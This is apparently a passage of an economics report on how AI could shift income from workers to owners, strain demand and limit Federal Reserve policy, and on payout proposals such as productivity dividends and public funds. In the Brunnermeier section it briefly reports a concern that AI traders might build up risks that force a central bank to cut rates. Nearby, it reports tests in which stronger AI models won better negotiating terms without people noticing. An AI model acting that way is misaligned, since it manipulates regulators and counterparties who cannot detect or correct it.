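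In the extreme case the average wage rises by 9.7% but total pay rises by only 0.5%, because unemployment goes from 3.8% to 11.9%. Nearly all the extra income goes to owners. Workers outside the cognitive jobs gain about as much as cognitive workers lose. Korinek and colleagues calculate that keeping cognitive workers' income at what it would be without AI would take about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined.

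The wage results depend heavily on how quickly investors can add capital. The researchers assumed, without a direct measurement, that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in what machines earn. If it grows by only 1%, the average wage in the extreme case ends up 9.2% below its path without AI. If investors can supply any amount of capital at the normal return, the wage ends up 30.1% above that path. The labour share falls to between 41% and 49% in all these versions, so it is a poor guide to what happens to people's pay.

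The model leaves out robots, which is a serious gap for Collins's argument. In the extreme case, wages outside the cognitive jobs rise by a third because AI makes office output plentiful and no machine competes for the manual work that goes with it. An office worker who retrains as an electrician gets the higher wage. If robots start to do manual work in 2028 or 2029, as Collins expects, those wages would rise less and the labour share would probably fall further. However, the evidence on robots suggests they will not spread that fast.

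The scenarios are also not forecasts, and Korinek and colleagues give them no probabilities. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language guide to the model, says the extreme case would probably need AI that improves itself and companies that adopt it quickly. Some of the economists who reviewed a draft thought this case was better treated as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest case already understated what the data show. Anthropic sells AI and benefits if people believe it will be powerful, though an estimate that AI could cut office workers' pay by more than a tenth does little to promote it.

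The researchers also asked nearly 11,000 American adults what they expected of AI. When they put each person's answers into the model, the median labour share for 2030 was 57.2%. The typical American's expectations imply a fall of about three points, a fifth of the fall in McCrory's extreme case.

### What the American figures show

The US labour share is at a record low. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' wages and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total earned from production in the country. According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), which cites Commerce Department data, 2026 is on course to be the first year with a labour share below half since records began in 1929.

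In a separate series for businesses other than farms, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the labour share at 53.0% in the same quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

The two numbers differ partly because they cover different parts of the economy. Nonfarm businesses produce about 76% of GDP, and the rest comes from farms, government, non-profit organisations and households. Official statisticians treat homeowners as if they paid rent to themselves, and count that rent as household income. Almost none of it is pay for work, so including it lowers the labour share of the whole economy. Including government raises the labour share, because much of its recorded output is its staff's pay.

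The series also treat the self-employed differently. A self-employed plumber who earns $80,000 adds nothing to employee compensation, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts roughly what an employee would earn for her hours as labour income, which makes its labour share higher.

Neither series matches the 60% starting point in Anthropic's model, which is a round number for a broader definition of labour income. The published 49.6% therefore doesn't show that the extreme scenario, at 45.2%, has almost arrived. Changes are safer to compare than levels. In *A new low for American workers*, Crosby (2026) notes that the business series stood at 63.9% at the start of 2000. It has fallen by about 11 points in 26 years, or 0.4 points a year. The extreme scenario requires a fall of nearly 4 points a year.

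That long decline is also the main reason not to blame AI for the record low. Most of the causes usually given for it are older than ChatGPT, including competition from imports, weaker unions, earlier kinds of automation and the growth of large companies with few serious rivals. Profits also rise and fall with the business cycle faster than wages do, so the labour share often drops when business is good. Crosby reports that corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion, or 9%, in the second quarter of 2026.

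Some of the movement comes from accounting. Both series count the cost of replacing worn-out equipment as non-labour income. Servers and software go out of date much faster than buildings, so when companies switch to them, capital's share can rise without making owners any richer. Sales taxes and customs duties are also part of gross domestic income, though they go to neither workers nor owners.

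A change of a few tenths of a point in the labour share from one quarter to the next means very little, because the figures are revised. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put the business labour share for the second quarter at 52.8%, then the record low. Statisticians revised the national accounts in September, and the record low is now the third quarter's 53.0%.

AI could have lowered the labour share without replacing any workers. When companies spend heavily on data centres, the firms that sell them chips and equipment make large profits, which count as capital income. This effect would end if companies stopped building data centres, and it would be weak evidence that AI can do people's jobs.

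US productivity data don't yet suggest that AI is replacing workers on a large scale either. Jason Furman, the Harvard economist who interviewed McCrory, said productivity had grown 13% since 2019, and he was unsure whether AI accounted for half a percentage point of that or none of it. McCrory had said earlier in the interview that, in Anthropic's usage data, AI looked more like a tool that raises skilled people's output than one that replaces them on a large scale.

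Pay has also risen while the labour share has been at or near its record low. In the year to the third quarter, nonfarm businesses' output per hour rose by 2.1% and real hourly pay by 1.0%. Reuters' *US workers’ share of GDP skids to fresh record low* (2026) described a productivity boom in the previous quarter, when output also grew faster than wages. This pattern is closer to the s = 2 row of the table than to so-so automation. But the rise in pay was small and uneven, and real hourly pay fell at an annual rate of 1.9% in the second quarter.

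The evidence supports a mild version of Collins's claim that work is losing value. Total income is growing, but workers are getting a smaller share of it. AI has probably contributed little to this so far, though nobody has measured its effect well.

### Who the owners are

If income moves from wages to capital, the effect on inequality depends on who owns the capital. If every household owned the same amount of capital, wages could fall to a very small share of income without increasing inequality.

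American households are a long way from that. *Bulls and doomers are both right on AI, says Ray Dalio* (Pringle, 2026) cites Federal Reserve figures showing that in the second quarter of 2026, the bottom half of households held $0.37 trillion in company shares and mutual funds, while the top 0.1% held $16.15 trillion. With roughly 135 million households in the United States, that averages about $5,500 per household in the bottom half, many of which own no shares, and about $120 million per household in the top 0.1%.

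According to the Federal Reserve, the top 1% of households held a little under a third of household wealth in 2025, the next 9% a little over a third, and the bottom half about 2.5%. Company shares were more concentrated than overall wealth because most of what middle-income families own is their home. The top 1% held about half of the shares owned by households, the next 9% well over a third, and the bottom half about 1%. If AI raises company profits and nothing else changes, most of the benefit will go to the wealthiest tenth of households, as Collins expected.

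AllMind AI mentions a net worth of about $2 million for the top 10%. That is close to the threshold in the Federal Reserve's 2022 household survey, which was roughly $1.9 million. House and share prices have risen since then, so the threshold in 2026 is probably somewhat higher.

A household needs much less wealth to cross that line than to live off its investments, but a high earner can still fall short. A lawyer who earns $250,000 and has $2 million, half in shares and half in a house, is in the top 10% by both earnings and wealth. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, pay in cognitive jobs is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, which costs her $28,750 a year. The yearly return on capital rises from 6.5% to 8.3%, which earns her an extra $18,000 on her shares and leaves her $10,750 a year worse off overall. If she had $10 million in shares, she would come out about $151,000 a year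 ahead. These figures leave out any jump in share prices, which would help her, and the chance that she loses her job, which would hurt her far more.

So "the top 10%" is probably too broad a term for the winners. Many households between the 90th and 99th percentiles of wealth belong to managers, doctors, lawyers and engineers who still depend on their pay. The people sure to gain from a shift towards capital own so much of it that their salary hardly matters, and most of them are in the top 1%.

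McCrory expects AI to widen inequality among workers as well as between workers and owners. He said at Harvard that the people who use AI most are already highly paid and highly skilled. Some people had hoped AI would narrow the gap among workers, because it can give beginners some of an expert's knowledge. If McCrory is right, how the lawyer fares depends on whether AI makes her far more productive. The model can't show this because it gives all cognitive workers the same wage.

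### Dalio's warning and the replies

Ray Dalio continued to warn about inequality in a September 2026 video for the World Economic Forum, where he said AI would be one of the greatest productivity-enhancing forces and also a bubble with "devastating effects on many people." He said inventors with good ideas receive capital, which creates very large differences in wealth, and most people don't benefit adequately. Pringle adds that nine of the ten richest people on Bloomberg's list made their fortunes in technology. Dalio doesn't think money alone would solve the problem, because "uselessness and money may not be a great combination" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2025, *Ray Dalio calls for wealth ‘redistribution policy’*).

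The two parts of Dalio's warning are in tension. If the AI boom is a bubble and it bursts, the people who own the most shares will lose the most money. The Nasdaq, a share index with many technology companies, rose 86% in 1999, but by October 2002 it had fallen 77% from its peak. A similar fall would shrink the largest fortunes and might well reduce wealth inequality for a while, though many workers would also lose their jobs.

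Conrad DeQuadros of Citi Wealth, another of Collins's colleagues, finds the present boom sounder than earlier ones because companies' profit margins are near record highs. His point about the risk of a crash is fair, but high margins and a low labour share are largely the same fact, since a company that keeps more of each dollar of sales as profit usually pays less of it in wages.

Ordinary people also own companies through their pensions, as a common reply to Dalio points out, but the amounts are too small to replace much pay. The Federal Reserve counts pension rights, including workplace 401(k) savings accounts, separately from shares and mutual funds, so the $0.37 trillion understates what the bottom half owns. Pension wealth is also more widely spread than shares are. Even so, by the lawyer's arithmetic, an office worker on $80,000 would need about $510,000 in investments for the higher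 returns to cover an 11.5% pay cut. Some pensions promise a fixed income, so the employer gains from a rising stock market and the retired worker doesn't. Young people, who seem to be having the most trouble getting into AI-exposed jobs, have had the least time to save.

A better reply is that competition can lower prices. In the accounting firm example, rivals forced the owners to pass their whole saving on to customers. If many companies can buy equally good AI, none can charge much more than its costs, so prices fall and people who own no shares gain as consumers.

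Competition between the companies that use AI isn't enough to give consumers and workers most of the gain, though. In Anthropic's model, the companies that sell goods and services compete perfectly, and the labour share still falls. Their prices fall to their costs, but those costs include the rent on machines, which is high as long as machines are scarce. Investors also have to be free to build more chips, data centres and power stations until the rent comes down. A few owners who control the supply could keep the rent high.

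Competition may be weaker in practice than in the model. Profit margins near a record suggest that companies have not been passing on all their savings. McCrory also described tests in which stronger AI models consistently got better terms when negotiating with weaker ones, and people didn't notice the imbalance. If that happens in real markets, those who can afford the best models may take some of the gains that competition would otherwise give to buyers.

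Michael Spence, a Nobel laureate in economics, thinks AI's transformation of the economy, the biggest in history, may barely show up in official statistics (Khanna 2026, *Now you see it, now you don't*). This can happen because GDP mostly counts what people pay for. If someone writes a simple will with a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $500, they have the will and keep the $500, but GDP is $500 lower unless they spend the money on something else. Korinek and colleagues leave such uses of AI at home out of their scenarios for a similar reason.

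If these uncounted benefits are large and reach people on low incomes, the income figures will exaggerate how much AI widens the gap in living standards. A family that could never afford a lawyer or a private tutor may gain more from a free chatbot than a rich family does. Spence is still concerned about inequality, because he also thinks AI could widen the gap in wealth. Free advice is worth most to people who still have an income. A paralegal who loses her job to AI may get excellent help with her tax return from a chatbot, but she still needs money for rent.

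## Whether there would be enough customers, and what a central bank could do

Collins claims that stimulus from the Federal Reserve (the Fed) would become less effective. One explanation is that the Fed couldn't bring unemployment down even if companies had plenty of customers. This fits his claim better than the more natural explanation, that lower pay could leave companies short of customers.

### How lost wages could feed on themselves

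The feared loop starts when companies replace staff with AI. People who lose their jobs or take worse ones spend less, so other companies sell less. Those companies then automate more to protect their profits, and the loop repeats.

The fall in spending depends on the marginal propensity to consume, the share of each extra dollar of income that a household spends. Suppose automation moves $100 billion a year from workers, who spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, to owners, who spend 40 cents. Workers cut their spending by $90 billion and owners raise theirs by $40 billion, so consumption initially falls by $50 billion.

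That $50 billion was income for shopkeepers, waiters and builders, who now cut back too. If each dollar of lost sales leads to another 50 cents of cuts, spending falls by $50 billion, then $25 billion, then $12.5 billion and so on. Because each round is half the size of the one before, the total fall is limited to $100 billion, twice the first.

The loop would grow only if companies responded to the $100 billion of lost sales in this example by moving more than another $100 billion from wages to profits. Ordinary recessions don't work like that, because profits usually fall faster than wages. AI could change the pattern by giving struggling companies a cheap alternative to staff, but nobody has yet seen this happen across an economy.

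The initial fall in consumption also depends on who loses the income. A software manager earning $180,000 probably spends less than 90 cents of the last dollar she earns. If the displaced workers spend 60 cents, consumption initially falls by only $20 billion. But people cut back more when they expect a loss to last, so a manager who thinks her career is over may eventually reduce her spending by nearly as much as her pay has dropped.

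With the original numbers, each 1% of GDP that moves from workers to owners reduces consumption by 0.5% of GDP. The typical American's expectations imply a three-point drop in the labour share, which would reduce consumption by 1.5% of GDP. The 15-point drop in Anthropic's extreme scenario would reduce it by 7.5% of GDP, nearly twice the fall in US output in the recession of 2008 and 2009.

But labour's share of US business output has already fallen by about 11 points since 2000, which is roughly 8% of GDP. By the same arithmetic, consumption should have fallen by about 4% of GDP. Instead, household spending is still about two-thirds of GDP, as it was in 2000, because pensions, public benefits, borrowing and gains on houses and shares kept people spending. An economy can evidently absorb a shift of this size over 26 years, but whether it could do so in four is unknown.

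### Why companies might automate too much

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses a model of competing firms to show that an executive who sees the loop coming still has a reason to cut staff. A firm that automates keeps the whole saving, while its rivals bear most of the lost sales.

Suppose ten equal firms each employ people at $50,000, and AI can do one person's job for $40,000. A displaced worker recovers 30% of her pay through benefits or a new job, so she loses $35,000. She would have spent half of that in this industry, which therefore loses $17,500 in sales. The firm that replaced her bears a tenth of this, $1,750, and saves $10,000, so it comes out $8,250 ahead. If all ten firms replace one worker, each saves $10,000 but loses $17,500 in sales, leaving it $7,500 worse off. A firm that keeps its worker while the other nine replace theirs does even worse, because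 it loses $15,750 in sales and saves nothing. A monopolist would bear the whole loss of sales, so it would keep its staff.

The result changes if AI is much cheaper. If it costs $15,000 per job, each firm saves $35,000 and loses $17,500 in sales, so owners gain even when every firm automates. In the model, though, they still automate about twice as much as would maximise their joint profits. The trap hurts owners as well as workers only when AI is just slightly cheaper than people. This "so-so" automation also does the most harm to wages.

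The model's results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that owners spend none of their income in the industry, and the problem shrinks when Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let them spend some. The second is that prices adjust until customers have bought everything the firms produce. Profits shrink, but no goods go unsold, and anyone who still has an income gets more for each dollar. So the model gives a good reason to expect too much automation, but it doesn't show that automation would cause a slump with idle factories, which would require prices or wages to adjust slowly.

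### Who else could buy

In the $100 billion example, owners save $60 billion of their extra income, while workers would have saved only $10 billion of the same money. Saving therefore rises by $50 billion, and consumption falls by the same amount. If owners put that $50 billion into new data centres or houses, it goes to the companies and people who build them, and this spending makes up for the lost consumption. If owners buy existing houses or shares, the sellers get the money and may not spend it on anything new. Spending on imports doesn't add to demand at home, so a $50 billion data-centre programme that buys $30 billion of foreign chips adds only $20 billion.

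Lower prices could shrink the gap before anyone has to fill it. If competition forces companies to pass on the whole $100 billion, the money goes to customers instead of owners. If customers spend 80 cents of each dollar they gain, consumption falls by $10 billion instead of $50 billion.

Lower prices can also raise exports. That works for one country, but not for all countries that automate at the same time, because one country's exports are another's imports.

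Governments can raise spending most directly. They could buy another $50 billion of roads or nursing care, or they could add about the same amount by borrowing $56 billion and giving it to people who spend 90 cents of each extra dollar. Private investment is less dependable, because a company that expects few customers has little reason to build anything.

### The Citrini Research scenario

The best-known account of the loop is a fictional memo, *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), which came out on 22 February. The memo is dated 30 June 2028 and looks back on a "Global Intelligence Crisis". CitriniResearch, James van Geelen's investment research firm, wrote it from an idea by Alap Shah and called it "a scenario, not a prediction". The firm was certain that some of it wouldn't happen.

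In the scenario, the trouble starts with software companies. By 2026, AI lets a customer copy a $500,000-a-year software product in weeks, so customers demand large discounts. These customers also lay off staff and cancel their software licences. The software companies respond by cutting their own staff and spending the savings on AI. In October 2026 ServiceNow, which sells software by the user, announces that it will cut 15% of its workforce.

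In 2027 the damage spreads to companies that profit from their customers' impatience. AI agents compare every insurance policy and delivery app for their users, and route payments to avoid credit-card fees. In big cities, estate agents' commissions for representing buyers fall from 2.5–3% to under 1%.

Displaced office workers take whatever jobs they can find. A product manager who earned $180,000 now makes $45,000 driving for Uber, and people like her push down pay for existing drivers. Professionals who still have jobs save more because they fear losing them. The economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027.

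The recession then becomes a financial crisis. Software companies default on loans from lenders who had assumed the companies' customers would keep paying, and some of those lenders are life insurers that had invested ordinary families' savings. Markets crash in November 2027. By June 2028, house prices in San Francisco have fallen 11% in a year, and banks doubt whether borrowers with excellent credit records can repay their mortgages. Unemployment is 10.2%, the S&P 500 share index is 38% below its October 2026 peak, and the labour share has dropped from 56% to 46% in four years.

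The most original part of the memo explains why companies keep buying AI during a slump. One company used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled while its total costs have fallen by $15 million. Companies ordinarily invest because they hope for higher sales, but this one can pay for AI with the money it saves on wages, even when its sales are falling.

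Anthropic's extreme scenario has a similar labour share to CitriniResearch's memo and even higher unemployment, yet GDP is about a third higher than it would have been without AI. So a collapse in the labour share isn't enough to cause the memo's crash. Spending has to collapse too, and in the memo much of that collapse comes from bad loans and frightened savers. A country with less debt could go through the same layoffs with a much milder recession.

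*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the memo "spooked markets" and divided its readers. A Reuters column, *Policy bazooka could fend off jobless AI world*, described a stock market "in a panic" about AI and jobs. It is hard to say how much of this the memo caused. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) reports that the software sector lost about a fifth of its market value within weeks in early 2026, and attributes this to fears that AI agents would replace software sold per user. The memo mentions a software crash in that quarter, so it probably did not start the fall. Investors who sell software shares may also expect only that software companies will lose business, not that there will be a depression.

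### Citadel's reply

The trading firm Citadel Securities replied within days in *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), mocking the idea that anyone could forecast mass job losses in 2028 when economists struggle to forecast payrolls two months ahead. Advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year. In a survey of working-age adults, the share who used AI every day for work was "unexpectedly stable", though it should have been climbing steeply if AI was about to replace them.

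This is good evidence that no crisis had begun by February 2026, but CitriniResearch had said the same. Job advertisements for software engineers had also fallen a long way since 2022, so the 11% rise started from a low level.

Citadel Securities also argued that the loop limits itself. If companies automate quickly, they need far more computing power, its price rises, and at some point people become cheaper again. This effect is real but may be weak. In the memo, an AI agent costs $200 a month and does the work of the product manager, who costs $180,000 a year, or $15,000 a month. The agent's price would have to rise 75-fold before she became the cheaper choice. The effect would begin much sooner for jobs in which AI saves only a little.

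Citadel Securities' main economic argument is that, by accounting definition, someone buys everything GDP counts (unsold goods count as purchases by the firms that made them). If measured output booms, total spending must have risen too, so demand can't have collapsed. This rules out the memo's "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the statistics but never circulates through the economy. The argument doesn't rule out the scenario itself, in which output shrinks in 2027, because companies won't produce what they can't sell, even if AI might allow the economy to produce more.

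Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, show how automation could leave companies with too few customers. In their model, workers spend everything they earn, so owners as a group can earn only as much as they spend on consumption and new machines. Suppose the economy produces $100, and owners receive $40 and spend $40. Automation then raises their share to 43%. If they go on spending $40, companies can't sell everything they used to, and output falls to about $93, where 43% of it is $40.

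| Long-run result | Before automation | Central bank does nothing | Central bank keeps full employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $100 | $93 | $110 |
| Workers' income | $60 | $53 | $63 |
| Owners' income | $40 | $40 | $47 |

The technology is the same in the last two columns. "Does nothing" means the central bank keeps the inflation-adjusted interest rate unchanged. Fornaro and Wolf call their numbers highly speculative and don't predict a slump. They also leave out the possibility that AI permanently speeds up growth, which could make owners spend more.

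Citadel Securities ended its reply by listing the conditions for a lasting fall in demand: much faster adoption, near-total replacement of labour, no government response, hardly any new investment and unlimited growth in computing. Near-total replacement of labour is too strict a condition, because a three-point shift in income is enough to cause a slump in the model if policy doesn't change. The other conditions are reasonable and make the scenario unlikely.

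Unlikely scenarios can still be useful, and CitriniResearch wrote this one to prepare investors for "left tail risks", meaning improbable but very bad outcomes. If Citadel's five conditions were independent and each had an even chance, all five would be met about 3% of the time. That calculation underestimates the chance because the conditions are linked. Very fast adoption, for example, would give governments less time to respond. The Fed already plans for disasters of this size. In 2025 it tested whether large banks could survive 10% unemployment and a 50% fall in share prices.

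Lichtenberg reports another partial defence, from the Financial Times columnist Robert Armstrong, who mostly sided with Citadel but raised the "Engels' pause". This is the economist Robert Allen's name for a period of early British industrialisation when output per person rose but wages stagnated. Allen thinks a similar pause began in Britain and America in the early 1970s. Output kept growing in both periods, so they are a precedent for decades of disappointing pay but not for a slump.

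### The economy in late 2026

Households were still spending in the autumn of 2026. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026), and the government had revised its estimate up because of consumer spending and AI-related investment. Unemployment was still low, though hiring had stalled.

Citadel Securities put AI investment at $650 billion, or 2% of GDP. But Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), estimated that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money goes on imports. Including the accompanying stock-market boom brings the estimated gain to about 0.6%.

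If Furman is right, American demand doesn't depend mainly on data centres, and an end to the building boom would do less direct damage than one might expect from the $650 billion figure. His view would also mean that AI investment is doing little to replace any spending that displaced workers might cut, though no such replacement has been needed so far.

None of this refutes CitriniResearch's memo, in which the fictional economy also does well in 2026 and enters recession only in 2027. The clearest difference so far is that real wages fall for most of 2026 in the memo, while in the actual data they rose slightly over the year to the third quarter.

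Adoption also looks slower than in the memo. Economists told Fed chairman Kevin Warsh in November that companies, not the technology, set the pace, and that AI use was "wide but shallow", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026). They also warned that white-collar workers might face a "China shock". After 2000, cheap Chinese imports wiped out many American factory jobs, and some towns had still not recovered more than a decade later, though national spending mostly kept growing. AI could similarly do lasting harm to particular groups without leaving companies short of customers.

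Demand could also slump if AI disappoints. *AI究竟是福是祸？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news service 财联社, describes two dangers that Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo raised at the European Central Bank's forum in Portugal. If AI succeeds, it could displace workers, cut consumer spending and cause a recession. If it fails to deliver, the money already invested won't earn the expected returns. Slok said AI-related borrowing made up nearly half of the year's investment-grade bonds, so many lenders would share the losses. Warsh told the same forum that he couldn't share the pessimism.

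### How an interest-rate cut creates jobs

The Fed controls a very short-term interest rate. When it cuts that rate and investors expect it to stay low, the rates on mortgages, car loans and company bonds usually fall too. People buy more houses and cars, and companies borrow to expand. Share prices tend to rise, which makes shareholders more willing to spend, and the dollar tends to fall, which helps exporters. Companies with more orders hire more people.

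Suppose a baker could earn $6,000 a year from an extra $100,000 oven, after paying an assistant to run it. At an interest rate of 7%, borrowing the $100,000 costs $7,000 a year, so she doesn't buy the oven. At 5% it costs $5,000, so she buys the oven and hires the assistant.

If ovens run themselves, a loan can pay for an oven without creating a job. A rate cut can even lead a company to choose a machine over a worker. The yearly payment on a $100,000 machine, repaid over five years, is about $23,700 at an interest rate of 6% and $21,800 at 3%. If a person would do the same work for $22,500 a year, an employer would choose the person at 6% and the machine at 3%.

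This effect is small, though, and a rate cut wouldn't change the decision for most employers. The cut also brings in customers, whose spending creates work wherever people still do some of the tasks. Cheap credit stops raising employment altogether only if machines can do nearly everything.

### Unemployment without a shortage of customers

Fed governor Lisa Cook described a more immediate difficulty two days after the Citrini memo came out. In *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*, Cook (2026) said AI could keep economic growth strong while changes in the job market raised unemployment. The extra unemployment might then not be a sign of slack, the economists' term for workers and equipment left idle by a lack of customers. The Fed's usual tools might not reduce it "without also increasing inflationary pressure".

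Suppose AI puts 1,000 accountants out of work while builders are short of electricians. If the Fed cuts rates, people order more houses and builders compete for the same electricians, so wages and house prices rise. The accountants are still unemployed, and they need time and training more than cheaper mortgages. Cook therefore thought education, workforce and other non-monetary policies might be better suited to the problem.

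This explains what Collins said about the Fed better than weak demand does. Rate cuts are designed to fix a shortage of customers, and they usually help until rates reach zero. When jobs vanish for other reasons and output is strong, cuts may not help much, whatever the level of rates. However, Cook was discussing a possibility. Unemployment was 4.3% at the time, and she expected AI to change the economy "ultimately for the better".

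Cook's fellow governor Christopher Waller was less worried. The Asia Business Daily's *Cook Warns "AI Will Weaken Demand-Side Monetary Policy"* summed up his view as "AI is controllable" and contrasted her concern with the argument that AI may affect employment less than many people fear.

In practice the Fed might not know which problem it had. If unemployment rose to 6%, some people would have lost their jobs to AI and others to weak sales, and layoff notices don't always give the reason. Simone Lenzu of the New York Fed argues that AI makes it harder to tell temporary downturns from permanent changes. Lenzu would keep the central bank's goals but have it watch companies' costs more closely. If sales are weak, inflation should fall as unemployment rises, while in Cook's case it should hold up. Warsh has set up a Productivity and Jobs Task Force. Its brief, quoted in Money and Banking's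 *Productivity and Employment*, is to assess the economic impact of technologies such as AI for the Fed's policy decisions.

Fornaro and Wolf reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In their model, the central bank can turn the slump into a boom, but inflation comes first. Automation reduces companies' need for workers, so at first everyone can stay employed only if real wages fall. Employers rarely cut pay in dollars, so prices have to rise instead. Warsh has argued the opposite, that AI holds prices down by raising productivity. In the model, that effect becomes stronger later, once companies have built enough machines to make the remaining workers more productive.

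The second limit is that a central bank can't cut interest rates far below zero, because savers can hold cash instead. An investment boom first raises the neutral rate, the interest rate that keeps employment full and inflation steady. Cook thinks this may already be happening. Once the boom fades and more of the country's income goes to people who save a lot of it, the neutral rate falls. If it falls well below zero, the central bank can't cut rates enough to match it. So the Fed might have to choose between inflation and unemployment in the next few years, and might run out of rate cuts some years after that.

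### Whether markets would pass a rate cut on

Markus Brunnermeier, a Princeton economist, raised a different problem at the Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole in August 2026. The Fed sets only the short-term rate, and traders' decisions move most of the rates people and companies pay. The Fed therefore relies on traders understanding its plans, and it learns about the economy from the prices they set.

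Brunnermeier fears that AI traders could upset this arrangement. They can study every speech the Fed has published, but the Fed and human traders may not be able to work out why the machines buy or sell. Long-term rates might then move for reasons the Fed can't interpret. People would also be less willing to buy during a sudden fall, because they couldn't tell whether the fall was a mistake. AI traders might also learn to build up risks so dangerous that the Fed has to cut rates to prevent a crash, whether or not employment requires a cut.

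Brunnermeier's remedies include simpler and stricter rules, less predictable communication and, in some cases, having the central bank direct credit itself instead of relying on markets. A central bank that lends more directly usually needs a larger balance sheet (the loans and bonds it holds), and Ann Saphir of Reuters notes that Warsh dislikes both. A simpler proposal is to test whether banks could cope if a widely used AI model failed, or if software companies suddenly lost their pricing power. The second test would cover the part of the Citrini scenario that hurt lenders most.

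These dangers have little to do with lost jobs. Brunnermeier presents them as extreme cases and expects AI's advantages in finance to outweigh them. But they could make a rate cut less effective even when the unemployed are the people companies want to hire.

### Using the budget as well

Governments can support spending without relying on anyone to borrow. They have more room to do so in a slump, because when goods go unsold, extra spending mostly raises output instead of prices.

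Fornaro and Wolf favour employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour. Suppose a displaced office worker needs $40,000 a year and a care home can afford to pay her only $36,000. With a $5,000 subsidy, the care home hires her, she spends her pay, and the home has no reason to raise its fees. The subsidy eases both unemployment and inflation, which a rate cut can't do. It would help less if machines could also do the care work, because a modest subsidy wouldn't make a person cheaper than a machine that costs a tenth as much. In that case the government would have to support people's incomes directly.

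Paying for this is harder when wages are falling, because the US government raises most of its revenue from taxes on income and payrolls. In the Citrini scenario, federal revenue is 12% below forecast just as more people need help. The government could borrow the difference for some years, and if inflation were low, the Fed could buy government bonds to keep down the interest rate on that borrowing.

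The main uncertainty is how quickly governments would respond. According to the Reuters column, policy could offset the job losses, but there is a real risk that it would come too late. Citadel Securities expected democracies to respond to mass displacement, while in CitriniResearch's memo politicians are still arguing in June 2028, more than a year into the recession. Congress passed about $2 trillion of aid in March 2020, within weeks of the first pandemic closures, but it did not pass the largest stimulus law for the recession that began in December 2007 until February 2009. The pandemic was an obvious emergency because it closed businesses everywhere at once. If AI displaces people one occupation at a time, Congress could take longer to agree that there is an emergency.

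## Paying the public a share: dividends, basic income and public funds

A payment set up in advance to grow as AI spreads would not depend on Congress agreeing that there was an emergency. Collins's phased "productivity dividend" may be such a payment, but AllMind AI's summaries leave out who would receive it, how much they would get and what would start each phase.

The word "dividend" doesn't make clear what Collins had in mind. A dividend is normally a share of a gain, so it should start small and grow with productivity, while a basic income is usually a fixed amount. But some advocates of basic income also call it a productivity dividend, arguing that today's wealth rests on knowledge everyone inherited. Andrew Yang, who ran for president in 2020 on a promise of $1,000 a month for every adult, called his basic income a "Freedom Dividend". Collins probably wanted something smaller or more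 gradual than that, since he offered his dividend as an alternative to a basic income.

### What a phased dividend might look like

Suppose the government paid adults a quarter of whatever AI added to owners' income. In an economy of about $32 trillion, where owners receive 40%, Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030 would give these payments to 260 million adults:

| Scenario | Extra income of owners | Yearly payment per adult |
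|---|---|---|
| Modest | $0.4 trillion | $380 |
| Substantial | $2.4 trillion | $2,300 |
| Extreme | $10.4 trillion | $10,000 |

The payment would phase in automatically, without anyone having to predict how fast AI will spread. In the extreme scenario, it would cover the 11.5% pay cut of an office worker earning $80,000, but it would not replace her salary if she lost her job.

Nobody can observe what the economy would be like without AI, so nobody can measure what AI has added. Congress would need a trigger for payments that statisticians can measure, and the obvious candidates are poor. If payments began when the labour share of US businesses fell below 53%, the first estimate for the second quarter of 2026, 52.8%, would have started them. The September revision would then have shown that the share had not fallen below 53%. A trigger based on unemployment would start payments in ordinary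 recessions and miss a long fall in pay.

It also matters who gets the money. With $260 billion a year, the government could pay $1,000 to every adult or $26,000 to each of 10 million displaced workers. The second option would do far more for the people who need it, but they would have to show that AI had cost them their jobs. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a similar US programme for workers displaced by imports, reached only a small share of them. A graduate who had never been hired would find it even harder to prove that AI was the cause. Paying everyone avoids the need for proof. It wastes money on people who don't need it, but the government can recover some of that through taxes.

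### Cash or assets

Under universal basic capital, the state would give people a share in capital instead of cash. The two policies can produce the same incomes. Suppose a worker earns $40,000, and an owner earns $40,000 in wages and $160,000 from shares. The state could tax the owner's income from shares at 12.5% and split the $20,000 equally between them, or it could move 12.5% of the shares into a fund that both own equally. Either way, the worker ends up with $50,000 and the owner with $190,000.

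A public fund and a basic income that both pay $10,000 a person would pay different amounts once capital income grows. If AI doubles the return on shares, the fund pays each person $20,000 without a new law, while the basic income stays at $10,000 until politicians raise it. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, point out that a fixed payment in a growing economy would soon stop mattering, and that owners would have a reason to lobby for it to grow more slowly than their profits. They find that only policies aimed at the ownership of capital, or the income from it, would lastingly reduce inequality once AI can do every essential task. By then, nearly all income would go to the owners of computers and robots. A basic income could still work, but only if it were funded by taxes on capital and rose in line with capital income.

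Their framework mostly shows the direction of each policy's effects. It doesn't estimate how much less people would save or invest under each policy, and it assumes that each factor of production earns roughly what it contributes. It is more useful for the distant case, where machines do everything, than for the next five years, when most people's income will still come from work and a payment of either kind would only top it up.

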